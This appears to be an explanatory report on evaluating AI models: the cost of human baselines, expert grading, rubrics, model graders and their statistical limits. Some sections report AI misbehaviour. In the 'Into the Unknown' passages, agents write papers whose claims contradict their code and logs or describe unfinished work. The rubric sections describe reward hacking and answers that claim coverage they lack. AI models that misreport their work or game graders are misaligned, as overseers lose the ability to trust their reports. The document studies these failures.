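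The new suite, too, was nearly saturated by the time METR published its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), which concludes that the method needs still longer tasks. In August, the web page where METR posts its results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still listed Time Horizon 1.1 as the current suite. According to Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, METR has meanwhile worked with Epoch AI on MirrorCode. Because MirrorCode's tasks start from existing programs, they can be very long without an expert having to write a solution first, but someone still has to estimate how long a person would need to complete them.

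Building long tasks is expensive even without a baseline. AI Engineer (2026) reports a hypothetical budget from a conference speaker named Heiner, in which building 1,000 tasks at 60 hours each and $250 an hour costs $15 million. Replacing the third of the tasks that models outgrow each year adds $5 million annually if the replacements take no longer to build than the originals, but they would probably take longer if they have to be harder.

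### When people cost more than machines

Running the models has also become expensive. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents on coding, web and science tasks, cost about $40,000 to run for nine models and nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face. Running everything eight times to measure reliability would have cost about $320,000. Evaluators can often shrink an older question-and-answer benchmark 100-fold and still rank models correctly, but the best reduction so far for agent benchmarks is about 3.5-fold.

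People are still the larger expense when an evaluation needs new baselines or expert grades. In RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research engineering tasks, one pass by a model costs $140 to $840 in computing time, excluding fees for the model itself. The human baseline consisted of 71 expert attempts. At eight hours each and $105 an hour, it would cost about $60,000, or 70 times as much as the most expensive pass. Expert grading for an evaluation the size of GDPval would cost about $380,000 per model.

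Computing eventually costs more than the human baseline when many models take the same automatically scored test. Eight runs of PaperBench cost about $76,000 per model. At that price, total computing costs would not reach the cost of a one-off $1 million baseline until about the thirteenth model. Few benchmarks with very long tasks may stay useful for thirteen generations of leading models, though evaluators can also spread the baseline's cost over weaker models.

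The price of the computing needed to reach a fixed benchmark score also falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, according to Cottier (2025) in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. He still expects thorough testing of the newest models to cost perhaps millions of dollars annually, because they do better the more an evaluator spends on running them. An expert's 32 hours get no cheaper, so if tasks keep getting longer, human baselines will probably take up more of the budget unless evaluators continue to replace them with estimates.

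## How experts grade AI work by hand

Evaluators can reuse a human baseline for many models, but experts who grade by hand must start again with each new one. OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, shows how to organise that work on a large scale. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks from the nine sectors that contribute most to US output, and OpenAI has released the 220 that its experts graded.

### From task to verdict

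Patwardhan and colleagues required task writers to have at least four years' experience and accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. The writers averaged 14 years. Each writer turned a piece of professional work into a request and a finished deliverable. OpenAI's models then flagged possible faults, such as a task that looked like five minutes' work, but the writer could overrule them. Three stages of human review followed. A generalist checked the task against the project's requirements, a member of the same occupation checked that a colleague could do it with the files provided, and a third reviewer worked with the writer until the task met the standard. Tasks went through five human reviews on average, so the full set needed about 6,600 reviews.

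Other experts from the same occupations graded the work. Each grader received the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and wrote a justification. This is a *blinded pairwise comparison*, in which the grader decides which of two pieces of work is better without being told who made them. In this case, a human professional made one of the two. Graders who compare work don't need to agree on what seven out of ten means, but the result doesn't show how much better one piece was than the other.

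Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review cases in which the first grader had preferred the human's work to GPT-5's. Most often, they rated the model's work acceptable but weaker than the human's. In about 29% of ratings they judged it unfit for use, including roughly 3% in which they judged it catastrophic, for instance because it gave a wrong diagnosis. In another 23% they disagreed with the first grader and preferred the model's work. They knew the first grader's verdict, so some may have been reluctant to contradict it.

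The written justifications take time, but developers can use them to see what to fix. According to the justifications, GPT-5 lost mainly because of bad formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they hadn't followed the instructions. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files thoroughly, including how the pages looked, its win rate rose by five percentage points.

### The hours per model

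Grading three outputs per task with three graders per output takes 1,980 comparisons per model, or 13,860 for the seven models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested.

The estimate of 2.7 weeks per model, with 132 graders each working ten hours a week, assumes that every comparison takes 109 minutes, the time for a grader's first look at a task. But each grader's 15 comparisons would cover only five tasks, with three outputs per task. If the second and third outputs for a task took an hour each, each grader's workload would be about 19 hours, or just under two weeks after recruitment and training. Ranking several outputs in one sitting may reduce the time further, since the grader reads the request and the human's work only once.

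The 109 minutes that grading takes also limit how much time a model can save at work. The professionals needed 404 minutes to do a task themselves, and GPT-5 was about 90 times faster. But if an expert checks each output and redoes the ones that fall short, the speedup drops to 1.12 times. If every check took 109 minutes, even a model that never fell short would be only about 3.6 times faster than a person. Checks at work might be shorter, because an employee wouldn't have to compare two deliverables and write up the reasons.

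### What 71% agreement means

Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with scores H₁ and H₂:

**agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|**

If one expert calls a comparison a win and another calls it a loss, that counts as no agreement. If only one of them calls it a tie, that counts as half. By this measure, experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Random grading would produce 50% agreement, or slightly more if it included some ties, so the experts were less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

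A simple model gives an idea of how reliable one expert is. Suppose there are no ties, every comparison has one right verdict, and each expert finds it independently with probability *p*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

**p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71**

This gives a *p* of about 0.82. A majority of three such experts would be right 92% of the time, and a majority of five 96%. The model counts every disagreement as a mistake, but two lawyers may have good reasons to differ over whether a short memo is better than a thorough one.

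Extra graders help less with a model's overall win rate, because the choice of tasks also adds random error. If a model wins about half its comparisons, the 71% figure implies:

**standard error = √((0.105 + 0.145 / graders per output) / tasks)**

With one output for each of 220 tasks, the standard error of the win rate (the typical size of its random error) is 3.4 percentage points with one grader, 2.6 with three and 2.2 with an unlimited number. To get the error below 2.2 points, an evaluator has to add tasks.

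Adding graders also doesn't correct a bias they all share. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original results, with wins or ties in 47.6% of comparisons, and did especially well on layout and appearance. GPT-5 did better on accuracy. If experts generally give too much weight to polish, 30 of them will make the same mistake as three, and their high agreement will make the result look more trustworthy.

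Agreement was highest for the weakest models, partly because graders agree more often by chance when one side usually wins. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who voted at random in that proportion would agree 78% of the time. As models approach the human standard, chance agreement falls and the comparisons get closer, so each verdict needs more graders.

### Limits of blinding and of the automated grader

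Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names but didn't change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader who recognises a model may let an opinion of it, or of AI in general, affect the ranking. Rewriting everything in a uniform style would prevent this but also remove part of what the experts are judging. Evaluators could at least ask graders to guess which deliverable a person made, then check whether those who guessed right voted differently.

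OpenAI also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, five points below the rate at which experts agreed with one another. The gap in accuracy is larger under the same simple model, in which the grader would be right about 74% of the time and an expert 82%. Experts' random errors also tend to cancel out when several of them vote, whereas rerunning the grader will probably repeat many of its errors.

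The 65.7% figure excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which the automated grader could not handle reliably. Some required internet access or programming languages other than Python, and the grader handled sounds other than speech poorly. It also agreed less with experts on the work of OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier findings that models tend to favour their own answers. Low agreement alone doesn't show whether the grader favoured those models, and the work of capable models is harder to grade anyway. But on other companies' models, the grader's agreement with experts was closer to the experts' agreement with each other, which suggests a problem specific to OpenAI's models. The researchers still recommend grading by human experts and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute.

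### Who scores GDPval now

Reported win rates have risen fast. In an update presented in 2026, Patwardhan and colleagues put the best model at roughly 74% wins or ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. A two-point gap, like the one between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, is about the size of the random error expected from 220 tasks. Epoch AI also publishes GDPval results, but it takes them from the public leaderboard, so they aren't an independent check.

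Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of the benchmark, GDPval-AA, with AI judges instead of professionals. At first a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared the outputs, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists three judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. For each comparison, the company picks one of them to judge two anonymised submissions from different models. Using judges from three developers limits the effect of any one judge's bias. In a separate legal benchmark, the company checked a similar panel for bias towards the judges' own model families and found little.

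GDPval-AA compares models' work only with other models' work, so it can't show whether they match a professional. It reports Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. As of November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1,866 points. Two rivals are within ten points and the margin of error is about 26, so the top three are effectively tied.

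Without expert grades, it can be hard to tell why one model scores below another. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between them. Astra took 24 steps per task and Sol took 45, so Astra's work may have been less thorough. AI judges may also value extra material more than a busy professional would. Experts could settle this by grading a sample of both models' work.

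### EuroExec

Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) used human graders throughout *EuroExec*. They recruited 47 people with experience in European finance, marketing, business or product management, who wrote 413 questions based on decisions they knew first-hand. Each question came with a checklist of five to ten points that a good answer should cover. Two experts from the same domain then graded anonymised answers from six models. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including reasoning and knowledge of local rules, checked it against the checklist, and ranked all six answers.

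A grader needed about five hours to grade the six answers to a question, or 50 minutes per answer. With two graders per question, the 413 questions would take about 4,130 hours, consistent with the reported total of over 4,000. That is about 690 hours per model and 88 per expert.

An answer counts as solved if its average mark is at least 3 and it meets at least 60% of the checklist. For 33 questions, the authors also wrote an ideal answer, which two other experts graded blind alongside the models' answers.

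| Answers from | Solved, all 413 questions | Solved, 33 questions | Average mark from experts | Average mark from an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 92.4% | 4.33 (33 questions) | – |
| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 39.4% | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 33.3% | 3.91 | 4.11 |
| Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 21.2% | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 24.2% | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 12.1% | 3.41 | 3.22 |
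| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 13.6% | 3.04 | 2.72 |

Arnal and colleagues conclude that the best models are well below the professional standard. The comparison favors the human answers, because the people who wrote them also wrote the checklists, which the models never saw. Experts also ranked the human answer first in 74% of gradings. This is better evidence, although those graders could also see the checklist.

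To make the questions hard for AI, the question writers also had to revise each question or its checklist until Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, met no more than 60% of the checklist's points. This took about 30 attempts on average and may have made some checklists idiosyncratic. For example, one question asks for a one-page memo on whether a German grocery chain should expand into Italy. Among many other items, its checklist includes capital spending for each of five years, broken down by component, which the question never mentions. The solve rates therefore don't measure how often models would satisfy an executive with an ordinary question.

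The two experts who graded one answer to that question gave it 5 and 3 for domain knowledge, 5 and 2 for practicality, and 4 and 1 for local fit. They nearly agreed on the checklist, giving it 2 and 1.5 points out of 8. Graders also agreed more closely on the checklist across the whole benchmark. Arnal and colleagues used Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how similarly two graders ranked the answers. It was 0.34 for the graders' stated preferences and 0.43 for rankings based on the checklist. Without ties, 0.34 means that two experts put a pair of answers in the same order 67% of the time, which is close to the rate for experts in GDPval.

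Despite this disagreement, the overall ranking of the six models was very stable. The ten harshest and ten most lenient graders put them in nearly the same order. Arnal and colleagues resampled the results and found that 150 questions would have been more than enough to establish this ranking, in little over a third of the hours. Ranking models closer in quality would take more questions.

Arnal and colleagues also had an AI judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, fill in the same forms. It put the models in the same order as the experts did, and its rankings of individual answers matched a typical expert's better (0.47 to 0.51 on Kendall's coefficient) than two experts' matched each other. They call this an artefact of the judge's more extreme marks. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kendall's coefficient depends only on order, which stretching the marks doesn't change. The judge may have been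 more consistent than a single person. Or it may have recognised which models are generally strong and missed the occasions when they answered badly, in which case it would be better at ranking models than at judging a particular answer.

### When the graders change

Arnal and colleagues warn that adding newer models will become increasingly infeasible as they lose access to these experts, unless they repeat the whole study. Other graders would give different marks. Most of the original graders' average marks fell between 3.5 and 4.0, while models next to each other in the ranking were only 0.13 to 0.37 apart, so a few lenient new graders could lift a new model past one or two rivals.

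Having the new graders also mark some old answers would take less work than a full repeat and would show how much stricter or more lenient they are than the original graders. With 150 questions, two graders, and one old and one new answer per question, this would take about 500 hours at the original pace.

GDPval has such a reference point because every comparison includes the same human deliverable. A grader's general leniency largely cancels out, though a new group of graders may still care more about layout or less about brevity. The reference point becomes less useful as models come to win most comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human's work with that of increasingly strong models, but experts would then have to compare the old and new reference points to keep scores comparable.

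AI judges get replaced too. GPT-5.2 led the first GDPval-AA with 1,428 points, but that score can't be compared with today's 1,866 because both the judges and the scale have changed. But a new panel of AI judges can regrade stored submissions without waiting for people to be available. Experts would have to make another 13,860 comparisons to regrade the seven models in the original GDPval study.

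## Rubrics that let models apply expert criteria

Experts can write their standards into a rubric once and have a model grader apply it to as many outputs as the evaluator wants, which moves most of their work from grading to setup. GDPval's method takes about 16 expert hours per task for each model, so a rubric that took two working days to write and check would save expert time from the second model onward. But this only works if the model grader applies the criteria correctly and the criteria cover what the experts care about.

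### Scoring an answer

A criterion is a statement that is either true or false of an answer, and it carries points. Criteria that describe harmful or misleading content carry negative points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula:

**score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ max(wᵢ, 0)**

Here wᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The denominator sums only the positive points, so a flawless answer scores 100%. A negative total counts as zero.

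Suppose a patient on the blood thinner warfarin asks about taking ibuprofen for a headache. A doctor might write four criteria, which a model grader then checks against three answers:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen unless a doctor approves | +5 | Yes | No | No |
| Explains that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | +3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
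| Suggests paracetamol as the usual alternative | +2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives an ibuprofen dose as though it were safe | −6 | No | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Without the negative item, answer C would tie with answer B, even though following C could harm a patient. Adding up points also lets answer B earn half the marks from easier items while leaving out the most important advice. One remedy is to group criteria and award a group's points only if the answer meets all of them.

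Rubrics differ in how finely they divide quality. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a single overall judgement, separate scores for qualities such as clarity, and *atomic* criteria like the ones above. With an atomic criterion, the grader decides whether something is true of the answer rather than how good the answer is. To check whether an answer suggests paracetamol, a grader only has to find the passage. To give the whole answer seven out of ten, it would also have to weigh a missing warning against a clear explanation and know what separates a six from a seven. The doctor already weighed these things when setting the points. Human graders also find narrow items easier, and in EuroExec two experts agreed more closely on the checklist than on which answers they preferred.

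Mistakes on separate items also partly cancel out. If a grader has an independent 15% chance of misjudging each of 20 equally weighted items, the random error in the total is typically about eight percentage points. But errors in the same direction don't cancel, such as when a grader accepts vague wording on every item.

### Rubrics in medicine and research

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues released in 2025, applies this method to conversations about health. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points, which took a lot of expert labour. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubricon* that rubric datasets can require hundreds of physicians or bankers.

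Arora and colleagues checked the model grader by comparing its verdicts with physicians' judgments of whether answers met 34 shared criteria. They used *macro-F1*, which measures accuracy separately for met and unmet criteria and averages the two. Raw agreement can mislead. If answers meet 80% of the criteria, a grader that always answers "met" will be right 80% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

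Physicians often disagreed about the same criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that about 82% of the variation in disagreement was not explained by which physician was judging or which criterion they were applying. Most of the disagreement arose from particular cases, so replacing a few unusual physicians or rewriting a few vague criteria would not have helped much. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't be used to separate real differences of opinion from inconsistency.

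*ClinConsensus* (2026) repeats the check in Chinese medicine on a larger scale. Two separate groups of physicians each made 82,500 decisions on the same answers from 11 models. The model grader's macro-F1 was 0.844 against one group and 0.808 against the other, so the choice of physicians alone changed the result by almost four points. At half a minute per decision, each group would have needed nearly 700 hours. An evaluator doesn't have to repeat that work for later models as long as the calibration holds.

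PaperBench, the test in which agents replicate machine-learning papers, needs much longer rubrics, with 8,316 items for 20 papers, or about 416 per paper. According to its acknowledgements, 22 authors of the original papers helped validate the rubrics, clarify methods and share extra material (*PaperBench* (2025)). The items form a tree in which a broad goal, such as reproducing one experiment, branches into smaller requirements until each is a pass/fail question about the code or results. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) describes how every branch has a weight and the weighted results add up to one score. An agent that reproduces only some of a paper therefore gets partial credit.

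At two minutes per item, grading one full run by hand would take a person about 277 hours. The model grader costs $1,320 for the same run, or 16 cents an item. PaperBench also has a cheaper version that only checks whether the code implements the paper's methods, without running it, so it can't show whether the code would produce the published results.

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses shorter rubrics for problems a researcher might meet during a larger project. Each problem should take a scientist at least three to five hours. Forty-five scientists wrote the problems, each with a full solution and a ten-point rubric. At least two other experts reviewed each problem before a final group review. The 60 published problems are split equally between physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI keeps the rest private so that it can detect whether the published ones have leaked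 into training data.

The points cover intermediate reasoning as well as the final answer. GPT-5 grades the answers, and an answer with seven points counts as a success. Wang and colleagues state that model and human judgements did not meaningfully differ when both used the rubric, but they still expect more noise than in their short-answer problems. Some items in the published examples offer half a point for partly correct work, so a single doubtful half-point can turn a success into a failure. In January 2026 the best models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5, succeeded on 25% of the problems. With only 60 problems, that figure has a standard error of almost six percentage points. The problems were also screened using OpenAI's internal models, and those the models scored well on were dropped or changed, which probably lowered the scores of OpenAI's models relative to others.

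| | HealthBench | PaperBench | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer questions about health | Replicate a machine-learning paper | Solve part of a research problem |
| Source of the criteria | Physicians | Benchmark team and the papers' authors | The scientist who wrote the problem |
| Points | −10 to +10 per criterion | Weighted tree of pass/fail items | Ten per problem |
| Result | Share of available points | Weighted share of items passed | Success at seven points |

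### Five ways to prompt the grader

Evaluators also have to decide how to put the rubric to the model. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods at the research organisation RAND:

- **Single rubric:** the model gets the whole rubric in one request and returns a score.
- **Rewritten rubric:** a model first expands the rubric with more detailed rules and examples.
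- **List of items:** the model checks each expert-written item in a separate request, and software adds up the results.
- **Decomposition:** a model splits a general rubric into smaller criteria, and software sets their weights.
- **Automatic optimisation:** software repeatedly adjusts the prompt to reduce errors on artificial examples.

They tested these methods with five models on material that experts had already graded: 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 answers about biology, and 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA. The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert score, as a percentage of the scale.

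| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Rewritten rubric | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| List of items | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Decomposition | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| Automatic optimisation | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The single rubric was best or nearly best everywhere, but checking items one at a time helped the smaller models on the biology answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, perhaps because small models lose track of a long list. Dev and colleagues therefore recommend using the single rubric by default and testing the item-by-item method for small models or long lists.

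These results are consistent with the case for narrow criteria. In the decomposition test, a model split up a rubric that experts had written for an overall grade, and software chose the weights from artificial data, so the pieces may have been worse than the original. The biology test used items that experts had written, and compared only checking them together with checking them separately. Experts can therefore write narrow criteria and still let a strong model apply them all in one request.

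Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with non-expert human graders. On the essays, the model came about three points closer to the experts. It also had a smaller average error on the biology answers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after allowing for differences between individual graders. The model cost over a thousand times less than the human graders. However, only three non-specialists graded each set, so the comparison doesn't show that a model can replace a biologist. The models tested are also old by now, and newer ones may handle complicated prompts better.

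### Into the Unknown

PaperBench's criteria could be detailed because someone had already done the research. *Into the Unknown*, released in October 2026, uses rubrics for research that nobody has yet done. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Each follow-up had to be unpublished and, if done well, worth publishing. Without knowing the answers, the scientists could still state what a successful paper would have to show.

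Claude Opus 5 turned those statements into a task description and two draft rubrics for each problem. One rubric covered the scientific goals and required files, and the other covered honesty, such as whether the numbers in the paper matched the logs. The scientists then made 112 edits to the descriptions and rubrics, about seven per problem. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and every condition they had to meet. They had no time limit, and the researchers restarted them up to five times if their work was incomplete.

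Nine agents produced 135 papers in 1,942.81 hours, an average of 14 hours per paper. GPT-6 Astra graded them all in 62.95 hours, or 28 minutes per paper. It judged each paper four times, and a paper passed a rubric item only if at least three of the four verdicts were positive. To be valid, a paper had to pass every item on honesty, completeness and scientific success.

No paper was valid, and 114 would have failed on honesty alone. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't finished. Only one submission was complete, though some of the gaps were fairly small, since the required files included records such as a dated plan written before the experiments. The grader found that 128 submissions had missing or inadequate records and 83 missed scientific targets. If the pass mark had been 90% of the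 items, GPT-6 Astra would have met the scientists' success conditions on four of its 15 papers.

GPT-6 Astra, which was also the judge, scored highest of the nine agents, passing 98% of the honesty items and 84% of the others. The human check can't rule out that it favoured its own work, because the scientists read only papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

In that check, each scientist judged whether three anonymous follow-ups to their own paper met the goal, listed the weaknesses they would raise in a review, and compared the follow-ups' quality and impact with the original's. The researchers split the responses into separate criticisms and looked for each one in the rubric. When the rubric covered a criticism, they checked whether the AI judge had reached the same verdict.

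| Subject of the criticisms | Number | Covered by the rubric | Same verdict, if covered | Covered and same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the goal | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% | 48% |

The last column follows from the two before it. The 64% agreement on scientific quality excludes the quarter of criticisms that the rubrics didn't cover. When those are included, the AI judge reached the scientist's verdict on about 35 of the 73 criticisms. Because the sample is small, the true value of the 64% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

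Some criticisms were hard to turn into rubric items. One scientist complained, "The paper do not tell a story." Another objected that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. Two rubric items covered this objection, and the AI judge confidently passed both because the paper compared its method with several others. The scientist agreed that the paper made these comparisons, but didn't think they explained why the method took the form it did.

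The perfect agreement on meeting the goal is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is based on experts' criticisms of papers that had all failed. A grader that found fault with everything could have done just as well. The check shows that the AI judge can find many of the faults a scientist would find, but it gives little evidence about whether it would recognise a successful paper. Testing that would require some good papers, perhaps follow-ups written by the scientists and mixed in with the agents' work.

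### How rubrics go wrong

Missing criteria are most harmful when developers train a model with the rubric, because training reinforces whatever earns points. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models before and after such training. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), a grader with the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, while AI judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but almost three points lower for conciseness and nearly one point lower for factual accuracy.

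About 90% of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should include, so the model learned to pack in more claims. A stronger grader during training reduced the drop in overall quality on medical questions from 2.26 points to 0.95. It couldn't remove the problem, because even a grader that applies a rubric perfectly won't penalise faults the rubric leaves out. Adding more items that penalise faults would help, but experts would have to foresee those faults. The judges without the rubric were also AI models, so it would be useful to know whether doctors prefer the original answers too.

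Tkachenko and colleagues found that HealthBench's expert-written answers don't score highly under its own expert-written rubrics. When physicians list everything a good answer could include, they may ask for more than they would put in a reply to a patient.

Models can also exploit criteria that don't fit the question. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a request to analyse the strategy and history of every company on the Nasdaq. A model-written rubric awards points for covering all the companies, using reliable sources and organising the material clearly. An answer can pass with a few sentences each on Apple and Amazon and a claim to cover the rest. A better rubric would reward an answer that explains why the request is impractical and proposes a narrower one.

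*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures this kind of gaming by having a stronger model regrade answers during training and counting the criteria that only the training grader marks as met. To counter it, the method leaves out some criteria at random at each step, so that the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in the rubric before training starts. Gaming is less of a risk in a one-off evaluation if the model never sees the criteria and its developer doesn't tune it to the benchmark. The agents in *Into the Unknown* saw their criteria, but the judge could check their claims against the code and logs.

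Overall grades become unstable when a submission must pass every item. *Into the Unknown* had two AI judges each grade the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of the submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 for only 57.7%. Claude Opus 5.5 graded individual items more consistently, but the few grades it changed were more often on items that decided the overall grade, while those GPT-6 Astra changed were more often on submissions that had already failed another item.

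A strict rule could also reject good work. GPT-6 Astra gave the same rating in all four runs on roughly 90% of the scientific items, which would correspond to about 97% reliability per item in a single run if its errors were independent. At that reliability, a paper that meets all 50 items of a rubric would pass a single grading only about 25% of the time, and about 81% of the time if at least three of four verdicts had to be positive on each item. Real mistakes cluster on doubtful items, so these figures are rough. A 90% pass mark would make the result much more stable, but a paper could then pass with one serious fault, such as a fabricated result. Evaluators could require papers to meet a few essential items, have an expert confirm any failure on them, and allow some failures on the rest.

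Criteria also become less useful as models improve. Some become saturated, as whole benchmarks do, and a stronger model may make subtler mistakes that no item covers. It may also reach the answer by a different method. One type of item in FrontierScience awards points for writing down a particular equation, so a correct solution that doesn't use the equation could lose marks.

*Into the Unknown* suggests adding scientists' new criticisms to the rubric as further items. But an expert has to read the new outputs to find out what the rubric lacks, so experts need to revisit rubrics every few model generations, even if they don't review every output.

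### Rubrics written by models

Models can write a plausible rubric in seconds. Tkachenko and colleagues at Handshake AI built Rubricon to find out how good such rubrics can be. GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics for a task, and the system keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then looks for gaps, in part by having one model write an answer that meets every criterion and a second model, which hasn't seen the rubric, point out what the answer still lacks. Finally, the system removes criteria that seem misleading or too easy to satisfy.

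A model grader scored the same eight answers with Rubricon's rubric and with an expert's. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.428 over four benchmarks, compared with 0.359 for GPT-5.1's first drafts and 0.393 for the best rival method. At a correlation of 0.43, the two rubrics put roughly 65% of pairs of answers in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

That is too low to treat a model's rubric as a substitute for an expert's. Perfect agreement isn't a fair standard, though, because two experts writing separate rubrics for the same task would probably disagree on some rankings too. The correlation between their rankings would be a better standard. Expert rubrics also contain mistakes. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded one benchmark's chemistry questions because the experts' criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision.

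To remove bad criteria, Rubricon drops any that the weak model's answers meet noticeably more often than the strong model's. This assumes that the stronger model is better in every respect. If stronger models tend to write longer answers, for example, the system could discard a sensible criterion about brevity. Automatic rubrics might then miss faults that are getting worse in newer models.

Fu and colleagues try to widen a rubric's coverage by asking a model for criteria from five points of view: a user, an expert in the field, a teacher, an AI researcher and a linguist. The combined rubrics picked the best of two or more answers 3 to 16 percentage points more often than the other methods they tested. With the strongest model they used, accuracy on one benchmark of general questions rose from 64% to 75%. But all five sets of criteria come from the same model, so a mistake about plasma physics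 could appear in every one.

Model-written rubrics seem more useful for training, where a developer needs thousands of them and can tolerate some errors. Tkachenko and colleagues trained a small model on Rubricon's rubrics, and its score rose by about 20% on new HealthBench questions graded with the physicians' own criteria. For evaluation, they recommend that experts always review and improve the drafts, which they expect to take much less time than writing rubrics from scratch.

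Two edits from *Into the Unknown* illustrate that review. One draft required improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions, and the revised version required at least four. Another draft stated that a quantity in a chemistry model tracks the model's prediction errors, and the scientist added that this holds only if the model was trained with that quantity in mind. A general reader could have spotted the vague threshold, but the second correction needed someone who knew the original work. Gaps are harder to spot than errors. Even after the scientists' review, the finished rubrics missed 18 of the 73 criticisms about quality and impact that the scientists raised after reading the papers.

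## Statistics that stretch a small number of expert grades

Even with a good rubric, a model grader makes mistakes, so evaluators usually have experts grade a sample of the same outputs. If the two sets of grades agree often enough, evaluators rely on the model grader for the rest. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects that this discards the expert grades after the check. Statistical methods can include those grades in the final estimate and use the model grader's scores to make it more precise. Evaluators then need fewer expert grades to estimate an average, such as a model's pass rate, though these methods can't determine whether a particular output is good.

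### Why high agreement can still give the wrong ranking

Suppose model A does good work on 60% of its tasks. The model grader accepts 85% of the good outputs and rejects 75% of the bad ones. It agrees with the experts on 81% of outputs and reports a pass rate of 61%, close to the true 60% because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out.

Model B does good work on only 57% of tasks, but it writes more persuasively. The grader accepts 95% of B's good outputs and rejects only 62% of its bad ones. Agreement is again 81%, but the reported pass rate is 70%. This ranks the weaker model nine points ahead, and scoring more outputs with the same grader would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

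Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a grader agrees with experts on a share *r* of a model's outputs, the pass rate it reports can be wrong by up to 1 − *r* in either direction. The grader is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true pass rates differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), which is 38 points at 81% agreement. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so without further assumptions, a grader would need over 99% agreement on every one of them to guarantee the right order.

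The ranking can reverse completely when the models are better than the grader. Suppose a test consists of yes/no questions, the grader's own answers serve as the key, and the models get right everything that the grader gets right. If the grader is 80% accurate, a model with a true accuracy of 85% scores 95%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 90%. A model loses marks only on questions that it gets right and the grader gets wrong, so a more accurate model loses more marks.

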